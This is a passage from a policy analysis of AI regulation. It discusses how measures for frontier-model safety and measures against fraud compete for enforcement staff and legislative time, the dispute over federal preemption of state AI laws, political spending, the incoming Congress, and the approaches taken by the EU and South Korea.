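Limits on open-weight models are the clearest example of a measure that helps prepare for more powerful systems but does little against today's fraud. A rule that stopped developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models might delay a serious cyberattack. It would do little about phishing, because freely downloadable models can already write effective phishing emails. A limit strict enough to cover those weaker models would come too late for the copies already in circulation, and would deprive banks and security researchers of tools they can run privately on their own computers. A legislator who cares mainly about fraud therefore has little reason to support either limit.

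The two approaches can also compete for enforcement money. Suppose a state attorney general has $5 million a year for AI cases, enough for 20 investigators and engineers at $250,000 each. If she assigns five of them to check whether frontier developers are following their safety plans, 15 are left for fraud. If each person working on fraud prevents $1 million in losses a year, moving the five costs fraud victims $5 million a year.

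Those five would make up for it if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 200,000. Nobody could measure so small a reduction, but the attorney general can count the fraud cases her office didn't bring. An official could use the calculation alone to justify moving all 20 people to frontier work, but would move none if she trusted only what she could measure.

Charging developers would avoid much of this conflict. The five people cost $1.25 million. If five frontier developers split the bill, each would pay $250,000, which is trivial for companies of that size. Britain's refund rule likewise puts most of its cost on banks, so it takes little from a budget for testing models. But fees can't increase the number of qualified people, and governments have to compete with the companies they regulate to hire them.

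It is harder to tell whether the two approaches compete for legislators' time. State legislatures considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025, according to CCIA figures reported by Broadband Breakfast. Very few of the laws they enacted were about frontier models, so frontier safety can't have crowded out much else in the states. President Trump signed an order on scams in March 2026 and one on frontier models and hacking in June, and Representative Lieu is promoting both a fraud bill and a kill-switch bill. These politicians don't appear to be choosing between the two approaches. A fraud bill and a frontier bill could still delay each other in the House, because several committees can work at once but all their bills need time on the same floor.

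### The bargain over state laws

The fiercest competition so far has been between the federal and state governments. One possible bargain would have the federal government regulate how companies develop AI and let states keep their rules on how people use it. This makes sense because a frontier model is the same in every state, while state prosecutors and consumer agencies already deal with local fraud. Developers would also have only one set of duties to follow. The Utah Republican Doug Fiefia and a16z both want roughly this arrangement, although they disagree about how strict the federal rules should be.

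Congress first considered a much broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced the amendment to remove it. Her state had passed a law against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices. Later proposals have become narrower, as the table shows.

| Proposal or action | State rules for frontier developers | State rules on AI fraud and other uses |
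|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, rejected July 2025 | Frozen | Frozen if they singled out AI |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Open to federal lawsuits and loss of funds | Also exposed if officials consider them "onerous" |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Displaced for three years | Largely kept |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Kept |
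| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Kept if they protect people more | Kept |

A president can't repeal state laws, so the December 2025 order pressured states indirectly. It required the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of the money left over from a federal broadband program. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

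These actions didn't follow the proposed bargain, because they also threatened state rules on use. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's law mainly addressed a present harm, discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state had replaced it in May with a weaker version based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC says the commission has no authority to displace state law.

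The June draft disappointed people on both sides of the dispute about timing. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze in court to challenge other state measures.

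Their worry is reasonable, because a policy against fraud can regulate how AI is developed as well as how it is used. Suppose Ohio reacts to the cloned-grandson scam by requiring voice-cloning companies to check for consent and to report how many scammers they catch. Both duties fall on a developer, although the aim is to stop ordinary fraud. The June draft, which displaced state laws on AI development, might have blocked both. The FRONTIER Act as introduced bars new state duties in only three areas, so the consent check would probably survive. But incident reporting is one of those areas, so Ohio could lose the reports if courts read "developer" broadly.

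Representative Trahan's revision of 19 November would solve that problem with *floor preemption*, under which the federal law is a minimum and states can go further. But it can be unclear whether a state law does go further. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had been injured, its law would set a shorter deadline than the federal bill but cover fewer incidents. A court could reasonably rule either way, unless Congress said that each duty should be compared separately.

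A floor also removes most of what developers were supposed to get from the bargain. According to Keith, Matt Schruers of CCIA told a panel on 1 December that companies want a harmonized national approach. A floor would let all 50 states add to the federal rules. Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress could make the federal law as strong as the best state laws and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. States would then have less reason to add their own rules. That might satisfy both men, but Congress would have to agree on much stronger duties than it has so far.

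### Money, the election and the new Congress

Companies were spending on this dispute long before the elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These early figures are not campaign totals, but they suggest that opponents of state regulation started with far more money. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. So the money was going into the fight over rules for developers, not into any dispute about whether to prosecute scammers.

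Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to control committees and issue subpoenas, but not to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. A bill that President Trump opposes will therefore probably fail, and he has supported action against scams more consistently than binding duties on developers.

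Congress can investigate without the president's signature, and Democrats and outside groups want investigations into whether AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and how the administration approved sales of Nvidia's chips to China. The chip sales have already led to hearings and could easily take up more of the new Congress's time than either fraud or frontier safety. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a plan that combines mandatory incident reporting, AI liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

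Democrats haven't decided who will do this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. A special panel could consider fraud and frontier models together and notice, for example, if two bills would create separate reporting systems, but existing committees have more experience with banking and criminal law. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which includes more than two dozen House members. It plans to help write bills and to tell Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

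The states may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general commonly enforce consumer-protection law, and California's also enforces the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. If more states pass such laws, more of these offices will have to divide their staff between scam cases and AI safety plans.

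### Europe and South Korea

The European Union pursues both aims through separate laws. The AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable models and also regulates some uses of AI, for example by requiring labels on deepfakes. Fraud falls mostly under payments law. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would require banks to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. Online platforms that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up would have to repay the banks. The European Commission supervises the most capable models, while national financial authorities supervise banks, so the two kinds of work compete less for the same staff. But this division leaves nobody clearly responsible for problems that fall between them, such as a voice-cloning tool too small to count among the most capable models.

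South Korea addressed both present and future harm in a single statute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks. But the penalties are very light. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The labeling requirement is also unlikely to stop fraud, since scammers who clone someone's voice won't label it.
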